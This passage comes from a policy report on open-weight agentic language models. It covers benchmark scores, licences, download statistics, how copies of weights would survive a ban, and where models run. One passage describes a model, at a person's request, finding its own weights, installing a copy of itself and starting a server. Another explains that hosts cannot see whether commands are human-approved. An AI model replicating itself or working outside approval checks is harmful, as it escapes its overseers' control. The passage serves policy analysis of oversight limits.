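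A score on one version of a benchmark means little on another. GLM-5.3 scored 88.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 41.8 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Version 2.1 no longer separates the strongest models. K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 all score between 86 and 89 on it, as do two of the leading closed models of that summer, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On version 4.0, K3.1 Pro leads GLM-5.3 by about 24 points. It also leads DeepSeek's improved V4.1-Flash, released on 17 October, which scored 42.3 according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*.

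Developers also produced most of these numbers themselves, in harnesses they chose. Moonshot tested K3 in its own harness, Kimi Code, and Qwen used Claude Code. The four SWE-bench Verified scores are a partial exception. Moonshot measured K2's, but the other three come from a February 2026 run by the benchmark's maintainers, who gave every model the same harness and instructions. In that run, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 76.8, only four points above GLM-5. This is clear evidence, independent of the developers' own tests, that the Chinese models were good at this kind of repair.

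Agent Arena ranks models using more than 17,500 real sessions in which people gave agents long tasks (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). The ranking is based on signs of success or failure, such as users confirming that the job is done, complaining or correcting the agent, and commands ending in errors. K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models, well ahead of K3, especially in running commands without errors, but only 13th overall. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 it had beaten GPT-6 Astra and finished within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, so Moonshot's benchmarks probably make it look closer to the best closed models than users find it.

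### MiniMax, Xiaomi and Tencent

Chinese developers have also released models outside these four families. MiniMax's M2.5, with 229 billion parameters, scored 75.8 in the February run of SWE-bench Verified, higher than GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 or DeepSeek-V3.2. The phone maker Xiaomi has released two models with contexts of a million tokens. According to *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, the larger has 1.02 trillion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and the smaller has 310 billion, 15 billion of them active. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, released Hy3 in July 2026 with 295 billion parameters. Less than two months later it published a preview of Hy4 with 770 billion parameters and four times the context. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Tencent launched Hy4 in early November, with vision and the ability to operate a computer.

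Even if a rule led Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai to stop publishing weights, at least three other Chinese companies could still supply large agentic models.

### The flagships that stayed closed

Alibaba has never had a fixed policy of openness. It did not release the weights of Qwen3.7-Max, its flagship of May 2026. In August it released those of Qwen3.8, which the Qwen team described as the first Max-class model to become open. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, as a closed model. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but if "flagship" means the Max models, Qwen3.8 was the exception among them.

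It is unclear why Alibaba made the exception. Willison relays a suggestion from the technology analyst Ben Thompson that the decision may have been influenced by a speech in which Xi Jinping urged his audience to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Competition is another possible reason, since Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 only days after Moonshot announced K3 and promised to release its weights. Alibaba did not repeat the exception for its next flagship.

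The open Qwen3.8 has fewer features than Qwen3.8-Max, the hosted version that Alibaba sells. Qwen3.8-Max accepts images, has a million-token context by default and comes with built-in tools. The open model handles only text, starts with a context of about 262,000 tokens and cannot turn its reasoning off. These differences matter less for an agent than they might seem to, because a harness can supply a search engine or a code interpreter, and users can extend the context themselves. Only the missing vision is hard to replace, and an agent that works through a command line can do without it. Z.ai similarly published the text model GLM-5.2 but kept a separate vision model, GLM-5V-Turbo, closed.

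MiniMax announced the newest large model, M4, on 3 December 2026, but it is not yet certain to release the weights. M4 has 2.74 trillion total parameters, of which 66 billion are active. *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the technical report, puts it ahead of all other open-weight models on 27 of 30 benchmarks, with K3.1 Pro leading on the other three. At launch, MiniMax's download page held only the report and a notice that the weights would follow. According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, the company wants to finish internal and outside safety evaluations first, which it hopes to do within weeks. Until the weights are released, MiniMax still controls M4, so the Chinese government can still reach it.

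A day after that launch, Alibaba released the first open model of the Qwen4 generation. Qwen4-35B-A3B has the same architecture as the closed flagship, but only about 35 billion main parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as small enough for a home machine and adds that the Qwen team plans to open more of the series. A model that small is harder for a regulator to find than the flagship, which would need a data centre.

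## What have American and European developers released?

Meta was the best-known American publisher of open weights before 2025, but it came late to agents. It released Llama 4 in April 2025, three months before Kimi K2. The larger of the two models, Maverick, has 400 billion total parameters and 17 billion active. Any company with more than 700 million monthly users needs Meta's permission to use it. Meta promoted Llama 4 mainly for handling images and very long documents. The coding score in its announcement, 43.4 percent for Maverick, came from LiveCodeBench, a test of short programs. Anyone could put Llama 4 in a harness, but Meta did not present it as a model for unattended work.

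Meta kept its next model, Muse Spark, closed, and Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* reports only that the company might open later versions. Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model released alongside an essay by Mark Zuckerberg. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that open American models were needed to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot.

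Meta released a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) gives it 816 billion total parameters, 42 billion of them active, and a context of a million tokens, and says Meta built it for coding and agentic work. Its licence lets many developers use it for free but sets some commercial limits. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, notes that Meta's more advanced Muse Wonder stays proprietary, much like Alibaba's Qwen4-Max.

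### Coding agents for one machine

Several Western developers have concentrated on agents small enough to run on a single computer. OpenAI released two in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Parisi (2025), in *Open-Weight Models Are a First from OpenAI in AWS Catalog*, describes both as suited to agentic use. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and gpt-oss-20b runs on devices with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI reported that the larger model scored 62.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Before the release, it also fine-tuned an unpublished copy of that model to test how dangerous a hostile user could make it. By the end of 2025, the two models had about as many monthly downloads as all of DeepSeek's models combined, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*.

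The French company Mistral released its first Devstral model, with 24 billion parameters, in May 2025. Mistral trained it to repair software inside a harness and reported a score of 46.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified. In December it released a successor of the same size, which scored 68.0 percent, and the 123-billion-parameter Devstral 2, which scored 72.2 percent. Z.ai and DeepSeek later achieved similar gains at a fixed size by training existing models further. Poolside, which specialises in coding, has also published a small coding agent, Laguna XS.2.

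Google's Gemma 4 (April 2026) and Meta's Muse Glimmer are more general. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) sets the published scores of their 30-billion-parameter versions beside those of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B:

| Test | Muse Glimmer 30B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 76.0 | 66.6 | 77.2 |
| Command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 51.7 | 43.4 | 60.7 |
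| Operating a desktop (OSWorld-Verified) | 65.9 | 58.5 | 75.6 |
| Calling many tools (MCP Atlas) | 75.5 | 54.2 | 62.5 |

Glimmer is clearly the better of the two American models at this work. It beats Qwen3.6 at calling tools and roughly matches it at repairing software, but falls well behind it on command-line and desktop tasks. Alibaba released Qwen3.6 almost four months before Glimmer appeared, and replaced it with the stronger Qwen3.8-27B in the same month as Glimmer's release.

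Hugging Face's staff also got Glimmer to install itself. They connected it to a harness and added a page of instructions that begins "perform the work; do not give instructions," which in effect rules out tool AI. When asked for a local copy, the agent inspected the machine and searched Hugging Face for a compressed version of its own weights. If there was none, it was instructed to download the full weights and compress them itself. It then started a server and checked that the new copy answered correctly. In a second demonstration, it set itself up on rented cloud hardware. A person requested the copy each time, so Glimmer was not spreading on its own initiative, but the person no longer needs to know how to install the model.

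Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (Willison, 2026) welcomes the change from Meta's "janky" Llama licences. Gemma 4, gpt-oss and the 24-billion-parameter Devstral models use the same Apache licence. It has no clause against autonomous use, and its copyright grant is irrevocable, so developers cannot change the terms for people who already have a copy. A legislature could still forbid what the licence allows.

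### Models that sell chips and cloud services

Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, so it gains when people run large models, whoever trained them. Its Nemotron 3 line began in December 2025 with Nano, which has about 30 billion parameters and was released under Nvidia's own permissive licence. The largest, Ultra, has 550 billion and was available by June 2026. HKU SPACE's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* reproduces an Amazon cloud notice describing Ultra as built for reasoning and orchestration in "long-running autonomous agents". Nvidia optimised Ultra for NVFP4, its own four-bit number format, so releasing the model also promotes the chips that support the format.

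Ultra's results do not match that description. Amazon (2026) compared it with other models and recorded 3.7 percent on DeepSWE and zero on Terminal-Bench 4.0. These scores may understate Ultra's ability, because Amazon was testing a competitor and a bad match between model and software can produce scores this low, as Kimi K2's failed tool calls on vLLM showed. But Ultra also scored only 3.0 on the independently run leaderboard for AutomationBench-AA, a test of professional work, where most of the other models scored above 45. A regulator who relied on stated purposes would class Ultra with the strongest open agents, probably wrongly.

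Amazon released its first open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) gives the model's size as 1.1 trillion parameters and its purpose as long agentic tasks. Ergo scored 74.2 on DeepSWE. In one demonstration, Amazon gave it a 31-word request for a chess program that handled every rule correctly. With no further human input, Ergo wrote code for the rules, the board and a computer opponent, and the number of legal moves it generated matched the standard counts exactly.

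Amazon said customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). It also has its own hardware to promote. Customers can download Ergo's weights or rent the model through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) describes a "Turbo" mode on Amazon's own chips that produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with a little over 400 in the standard service. People who download the weights get the same abilities but not that speed, so Amazon can give the weights away and still expect many users to pay for its computers.

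### Substitutes for Chinese models, and models for research

The American start-up Reflection AI has no cloud business to find customers for. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*, explain that its first model, Beam, could serve Western companies and governments that will not or cannot use Chinese models. Reflection described Beam on 5 October 2026 and published the weights on 16 October. The model has 501 billion parameters, and Reflection trained it to finish tasks in fewer tokens, which makes each task cheaper. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, points out that, by the companies' own figures, neither Beam nor Muse Spark Open matches the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

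Thinking Machines Lab, another American start-up, released Inkling in the summer of 2026. According to Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, it has 975 billion total parameters, with 41 billion active. Arcee AI, a smaller American company, has also trained its own large model, Trinity-Large.

To understand why a model behaves as it does, researchers need its training data and code as well as its weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. It contrasts them with Switzerland's national model, for which a public consortium released the weights, data and training code together. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, does the same with its OLMo models. Outsiders can learn the most about how training produces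 an agent from the Swiss and OLMo releases, though these models are much weaker agents than Ergo.

The main releases compare as follows:

| Release | Weights available | Total parameters | Active parameters | Licence | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400B | 17B | Llama 4 Community License | LiveCodeBench: 43.4 |
| Devstral | May 2025 | 24B | all | Apache 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified: 46.8 |
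| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117B | 5.1B | Apache 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified: 62.4 |
| Devstral 2 | December 2025 | 123B | all | Modified MIT | SWE-bench Verified: 72.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 31B | all | Apache 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified: 66.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | By June 2026 | 550B | — | — | DeepSWE: 3.7 |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | 30B | all | Apache 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified: 76.0 |
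| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | 816B | 42B | Muse Model License | DeepSWE: 56.6 |
| Beam | 16 October 2026 | 501B | — | — | DeepSWE: 42.0 |
| Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 1.1T | — | — | DeepSWE: 74.2 |

The SWE-bench figures come from the developers and the DeepSWE figures from Amazon. DeepSWE is a different and newer test, so Muse Spark Open's score of 56.6 doesn't show that it is a worse agent than the much smaller Glimmer.

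### How many large American models are Chinese underneath?

Most American releases above 100 billion parameters are built on Chinese models, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's Summer 2026 report on its own platform. The way Hugging Face counted suggests that American companies retrain Chinese models and put their own names on them less often than this finding implies.

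The count covers models published on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the report, lists what qualified as building on a Chinese model: fine-tuning it, quantising it, converting it to another file format or adapting it to particular hardware. Only fine-tuning normally changes what the model has learned. The others produce a copy that is smaller or runs better on certain chips.

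Chip companies make many such copies. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new model repositories in 2026, more than any other organisation. AMD uploaded many conversions of very large models but no original model of that size. Suppose AMD uploads ten versions of Kimi K2.5 for its chips and Thinking Machines uploads Inkling. Ten of these eleven American releases would be versions of a Chinese model, and the only new agent would be Inkling, which is American.

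The finding is good evidence about who supplies the large models that American companies work with, but weak evidence about whether those companies can train their own. The report lists Inkling, the Nemotron 3 line and Trinity-Large as original American models with more than 100 billion parameters. Its count also ended before Muse Spark Open, Beam and Ergo came out.

Some of these developers do depend on Chinese models, including for models too small for this count. In January 2026 the Allen Institute, which is devoted to full openness, published SERA, a family of coding agents with open training data. It made the 32-billion-parameter version by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which it found a better starting point for an agent than its own OLMo model of the same size.

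### What a Western rule would reach

If the United States and Europe adopted a tool-only rule and China did not, the rule could stop Amazon, Meta, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, Mistral and the start-ups from publishing more agents. How much of the existing stock came from such developers depends on what one counts. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports a study of downloads of popular new models on Hugging Face in 2025. In that study, Chinese developers accounted for 44.2 percent, American developers for 27.9 percent, British developers for 2.7 percent and German developers for 2.4 percent. Individual users, whatever their country, accounted for another 13.9 percent. The Western share was therefore roughly a third, but the figures include many models that could never work as agents.

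For the strongest agents, Amazon's comparison is more useful. It covers six Western open-weight models and two Chinese ones:

| Model | Developer's country | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AutomationBench-AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| Ergo | United States | 46.2 | 70.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 36.9 | 62.2 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 30.1 | 57.8 |
| Inkling 2 Small | United States | 12.9 | 45.6 |
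| Muse Spark Open | United States | 5.1 | 49.7 |
| Beam | United States | 4.5 | 48.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | United States | 0.0 | 3.0 |

Amazon had an interest in a good result for Ergo and ran the Terminal-Bench tests itself, but it still put K3.1 Pro at 63.3, close to the 65.7 that Moonshot reported. A competitor's test therefore supports Moonshot's figure. K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks in the comparison, while Ergo won on FrontierSWE v2 and on Amazon's three internal tests. Europe publishes few large models, but Mistral's model beat every American model except Ergo on both tests in the table.

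Six of the eight models are Western, but that proportion means little because Amazon left out DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax. The ranking matters more. Non-Western models have the best score in both columns, so those scores would be the same if no Western developer had ever published weights. Much the same is true of small models, where a user who lost Muse Glimmer could switch to Qwen3.8-27B. A rule covering only Western developers would therefore reduce the number of suppliers but do little to limit what a determined user can download.

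A tool-only rule would be hardest on the customers Reflection had in mind, the companies and governments that cannot use Chinese models. They are also among the users most likely to obey a law against autonomous agents.

Derivatives of Chinese models add little to the rule's reach. A Western government could order AMD to take down its conversions of Kimi K2.5, since AMD is an American company. But Moonshot's original would still be available from China, and users could redo the conversion themselves.

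## How many copies are in circulation?

Nobody knows how many copies of these models exist. People usually cite the number of downloads from Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their weights, but some downloads leave no copy behind and others lead to dozens. Even a very cautious estimate from these figures gives thousands of copies of the popular models.

### What Hugging Face counts

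Hugging Face records a download when a computer requests a particular file from its servers. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, this is usually config.json, a small settings file that accompanies the weights. Counting only one file prevents a model split into fifty pieces from registering as fifty downloads. But the site also counts HEAD requests, which retrieve information about a file without downloading it. A program that only checks whether its saved copy is up to date can therefore add to the total without receiving any weights.

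Download counts can be higher or lower than the number of copies in use. If a software company tests its product with gpt-oss-20b fifty times a day, each time downloading the model to an empty rented machine, it adds about 1,500 downloads a month and leaves no lasting copy. A bank that downloads the model once and installs it on 40 servers has 40 copies but adds one download. The count also leaves out downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

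The download totals are also unstable. In five days in June 2026, the "all-time" count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 6.7 million to 6.0 million, though a cumulative total should never fall. A user reported this and similar falls for two Qwen3.5 models in a support thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), and a Hugging Face staff member replied that it was a known issue.

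Only publishers can get better data. Hugging Face offers organisations a paid add-on that gives them anonymised logs of every request for their models, which they can use to estimate the number of different users. The logs don't record how many further copies each user made.

### The ATOM Report

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. It excludes models that do not generate text, because their downloads would dominate the totals. One of these, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is a tiny model that helps software compare pieces of text and cannot act as an agent. It received about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*.

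By March 2026, Lambert and Brand had counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones. The total, 2.04 billion, was six times the total a year earlier. For the period up to July 2025, they used monthly figures that Hugging Face gave them for six large developers. Since then, they have recorded the totals for all public models every day.

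They also report over 3 billion downloads for the same 1,500 models in the same period, but don't reconcile the two totals. The most likely cause is that they removed abnormal spikes from the older data before adding up the regions, but not from the larger figure. The older data also covered only six developers, so the regional totals may miss some early downloads of other companies' models. If filtering explains most of the gap, they judged up to a third of the recorded downloads too erratic to trust.

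About three quarters of the downloads went to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Small models are cheap to run, so more people use them, but programmers also prefer them for automated tests. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer received 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

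To compare models of different sizes, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of downloads that model m has received t days after release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count among leading models in the same size class, b, at the same age. A score above 1 means the model would rank in the top ten for its size. Lambert and Brand use the tenth-highest count because a single very popular model would distort an average.

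OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 429,000 downloads after a week, when the tenth-placed model of its size had about 22,000, so it scored 19. After 180 days it had 21.5 million and scored 20. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, scored 17 after one week, 19 after two and 11 after 60 days. A fairly large model can therefore spread quickly and still have fewer downloads than a small one. Nemotron 3 Super had 5.2 million downloads after 60 days, while Qwen3.5-4B had 6.3 million at the same age but scored only 4.

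A low score can be misleading too. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days, which gave it a score of 0.6, but by 23 May 2026, less than three months later, it had 16 million. A few automated services could cause such a jump as easily as millions of new users could.

### Alibaba's 3 billion downloads

In August 2026 Alibaba said its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads and that other people had made more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face had just published much lower figures of 2.045 billion Qwen downloads so far that year and 151,448 derivatives, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model, by a smaller margin*.

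The two download figures may not cover the same period. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that the 3 billion downloads came in the previous six months. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms, including ModelScope.

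The difference between the totals is one of the few clues to how many downloads happen outside Hugging Face, so it matters which reading is right. Other platforms must have supplied about a billion downloads in six months if Rai is right, but far fewer if the figure is cumulative. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found that Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters had more than 750 million downloads on Hugging Face in 2025 alone. Adding these to the 2026 count gives about 2.8 billion, which leaves only about 200 million of a cumulative total for every other platform and for Qwen's remaining downloads before 2026. The cumulative reading seems more likely because companies usually announce milestones that way, but it would mean that ModelScope adds less to the worldwide total than one might expect.

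Hugging Face's figure of 2,045 million for Qwen covers only about seven months, but it also almost equals Lambert and Brand's total for all developers. Qwen's downloads were growing quickly, and Hugging Face probably included Qwen's search models and others that Lambert and Brand leave out.

The counts of derivatives differ mostly because they use different definitions. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 if it included every model whose uploader had tagged it "Qwen". If the ratio was the same in August, the broader count would have been about 270,000, not far below Alibaba's claim. The narrower count had grown to more than 170,000 by December, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's estimate of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day.

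Some derivatives are adapters, small files of adjustments that do nothing without the original model. Others contain the whole model, usually in compressed form, such as conversions to GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses to run models on ordinary computers. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face held 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models by August, only 54 of them published by Qwen. With more than 460 Qwen models released, that is an average of about 60 conversions each, nearly all controlled by someone other than Alibaba.

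### How many of these are agents?

Most of the downloads are of models that would make poor agents. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes as of 23 May 2026. These 70 models had about 2.35 billion downloads between them. Only six of the 70 are clearly models that their developers trained or promoted for work as agents:

| Model | Downloads by 23 May 2026 |
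|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.3 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.0 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.7 million |
| GLM-5 (eight-bit version) | 7.9 million |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 3.8 million |

Together they had about 146 million downloads, or 6 percent of the total. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from 2024, had more by itself. Including all the Qwen3 models on the list with at least 8 billion parameters would raise the share to 12 percent. That count is generous, because even the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 did poorly as an agent in Moonshot's tests.

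These percentages are rough. The list omits models that just missed the top ten, such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which had 12.7 million downloads after 60 days. It also predates most of the strongest agents, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8.

The share has probably risen since May, mainly because of agents small enough to run on one machine. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) records 1.14 million downloads for Ornith-1.0-35B, a coding agent, less than four weeks after its release. Tencent's Hy3, which is over eight times as large, had 11,800 after two weeks. But theCUBE Research notes that by August no model released in 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded, and that models above 70 billion parameters accounted for just 3 percent of the year's downloads. The strongest agents therefore make up a very small share of downloads.

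Even if only a small fraction of downloads leave a lasting copy, a popular model can have many copies. Kimi K2.5 had 11.7 million downloads by May. If one in a thousand left a lasting copy, there would be 11,700 copies, and if one in ten thousand did, there would be 1,170. The true fraction is unknown, and it is probably lower for large models because few people have hundreds of gigabytes to spare for a model they don't use.

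### Would any copies survive?

Suppose there are N copies of a model, and each has probability p of disappearing in any year because the owner deletes it, a disk fails or the police seize it. Suppose also that nobody makes new copies and that copies disappear independently of each other.

A given copy lasts one year with probability 1 − p, and t years with probability (1 − p)^t. The chance that it disappears within t years is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^t. The chance that all N copies disappear is that number multiplied by itself N times, so the probability that at least one survives is

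1 − (1 − (1 − p)^t)^N.

With p = 0.5 and t = 10, a single copy has a chance of 1 in 1,024. A thousand copies would leave about one survivor on average, and the chance of having at least one is 62 percent. With 10,000 copies it is over 99.9 percent. These are the chances that at least one copy lasts ten years at various rates of loss:

| Copies lost each year | 100 copies at the start | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
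|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 9% | 62% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 90% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Ordinary neglect probably won't eliminate a popular model. On these assumptions, though, a government that destroyed 70 percent of the remaining copies every year would probably eliminate all 10,000 within a decade. But both assumptions are wrong, in opposite directions.

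Many copies can disappear together. All 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models are on Hugging Face, and a single order to the company could remove them, so they are closer to one copy when calculating the chances of survival. The same applies to a model that a cloud company stores in twenty data centres and would delete from all of them if its lawyers said so.

Owners may also lose interest at about the same time. According to Hugging Face's spring review, engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average. When a better model comes out, thousands of people may delete the old one in the same month to free up space.

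A risk shared by every copy limits the chance that any survive. If some event had a 10 percent chance of destroying every copy within ten years, the chance of survival could not exceed 90 percent, even with a billion copies. Such an event is hard to imagine for files on private disks in dozens of countries. But because copies can share risks, N should be the number of groups of copies that could disappear separately, which is much smaller than the number of files but probably still large for a popular model.

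Recopying has a much larger effect, in the other direction. Suppose owners lose half the copies each year, but each surviving copy is copied once. The number then stays level on average. A model that starts with 20 copies has about a 95 percent chance of surviving for ten years, compared with 2 percent if nobody recopies it. If owners lose 70 percent a year, the same rate of recopying raises the chance for a model with 1,000 copies from 0.6 percent to 88 percent. A campaign would have to destroy copies faster than people made them, and making one takes a single command and enough disk space.

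People often recopy models even while the original is still available. *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an analysis by the automated publication The Stochastic Parrot, traced downloads in September 2026 back to each model's original developer. Other people's accounts supplied 38 percent of the downloads for Qwen, 70 percent for Mistral and 8 percent for OpenAI. These accounts' uploads include fine-tuned models, adapters and compressed copies. If Mistral closed its account, most of the downloads traced to it could continue, whereas OpenAI's users depend much more on the original page.

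Model weights have continued to circulate after developers tried to withdraw or restrict them. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later, explaining that they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then other users had downloaded the weights, which they re-uploaded to Hugging Face under their own accounts. A year earlier, Meta had offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had shared them as a torrent, which lets users' computers pass a file directly to one another. Meta got some of the links removed, but people kept sharing the files.

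Neither company could do much more than ask websites to remove the files, and ordinary users had little to fear from keeping a copy. A criminal ban would probably lead more people to delete their copies and fewer to share them, at least in countries that enforced it. It would also give anyone who wanted to keep using a model a reason to make a spare copy before it took effect.

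## Where do the models run?

The strongest agents usually run in data centres, however many copies survive. How much this helps a government depends on what the companies that own the machines can see and switch off.

### Five places to run the same model

Suppose the programmer with the failing calendar test uses GLM-5.2. Her harness stays on her laptop, but she has five options for where to run the model.

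A user can send requests to Z.ai, which made the model and sells access to it through an API, an interface that lets other people's software use the model. Z.ai can read the requests, log them and close the user's account. The Chinese government can give Z.ai orders.

She can also use a third-party host, one of many companies that download the weights and sell access to their own copies. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K3, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hosts. NVIDIA also offers K3 in a trial service under its own terms. The host can read her requests and cut her off, but the model's developer sees nothing.

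The third choice is to rent a server from a cloud company and install the model herself. The company knows who is paying and which chips she is using, and it can shut the machine down, but it does not normally look at what the machine is computing.

Her employer could instead buy the servers, which would let it log everything. Outsiders would see little more than the chip purchase and the electricity bill.

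Finally, she can run a smaller model on her own computer, where nobody else sees how she uses it. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, notes that this makes it hard to fully know how people use open-weight models.

Even a host that reads every request cannot see whether a person approves each command before it runs, which is the setting that matters most for a tool-only law. The host receives the list of tools, the model's calls and the results, but the approval prompt appears on the programmer's laptop. The host could guess from the timing, since nobody reads a hundred commands in two minutes, but a slow agent running without approval would look much like a careful person checking each command.

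### How much memory a model needs

The memory needed to hold a model's weights is

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 5.6 trillion bytes, or 5.6 terabytes. A quantised copy at 4 bits takes 1.4 terabytes, which 问舟 considers out of reach for a single machine with consumer graphics cards. The same sum for some other models gives:

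| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8T | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB |
| GLM-5.2 | 753B | 1.5 TB | 377 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 234 GB | 59 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27B | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| SmolLM2-135M | 135M | 270 MB | 68 MB |

Real files are often a bit larger, because most quantised models keep some parts at higher precision. An agent also needs working memory for the text of its task, and needs more as the task goes on.

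Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has about 1.1 terabytes. GLM-5.2 fits on that server at 8 bits per parameter, but K3.1 Pro does not fit even at 4. All of K3.1 Pro's experts have to be in memory, because each token may need different ones. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants* cites analysts who expect few users to run K3, which is the same size as K3.1 Pro, on their own hardware.

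Compression can make a model small enough to fit in a phone's memory. The start-up PrismML reduced Qwen3.6-27B from 54 gigabytes to 5.9 by limiting each weight to three possible values, and to 3.9 by limiting each weight to two. According to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B*, an iPhone with 12 gigabytes of memory lets an app use about 6, so the smallest version fits.

The compression has a cost, and agents bear more of it than most uses:

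| Ability | Original (54 GB) | Three values (5.9 GB) | Two values (3.9 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Tool calling | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |

The 14-point fall in tool calling is the largest among the six categories PrismML tested. The score comes from BFCL and tau-bench, whose tasks are fairly short. An agent that works for hours makes hundreds of calls, with many more chances to fail, so the loss on long jobs may well be greater. PrismML also demonstrated the model on a phone, but the image had already been processed, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how long a user would wait.

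### What passes through OpenRouter

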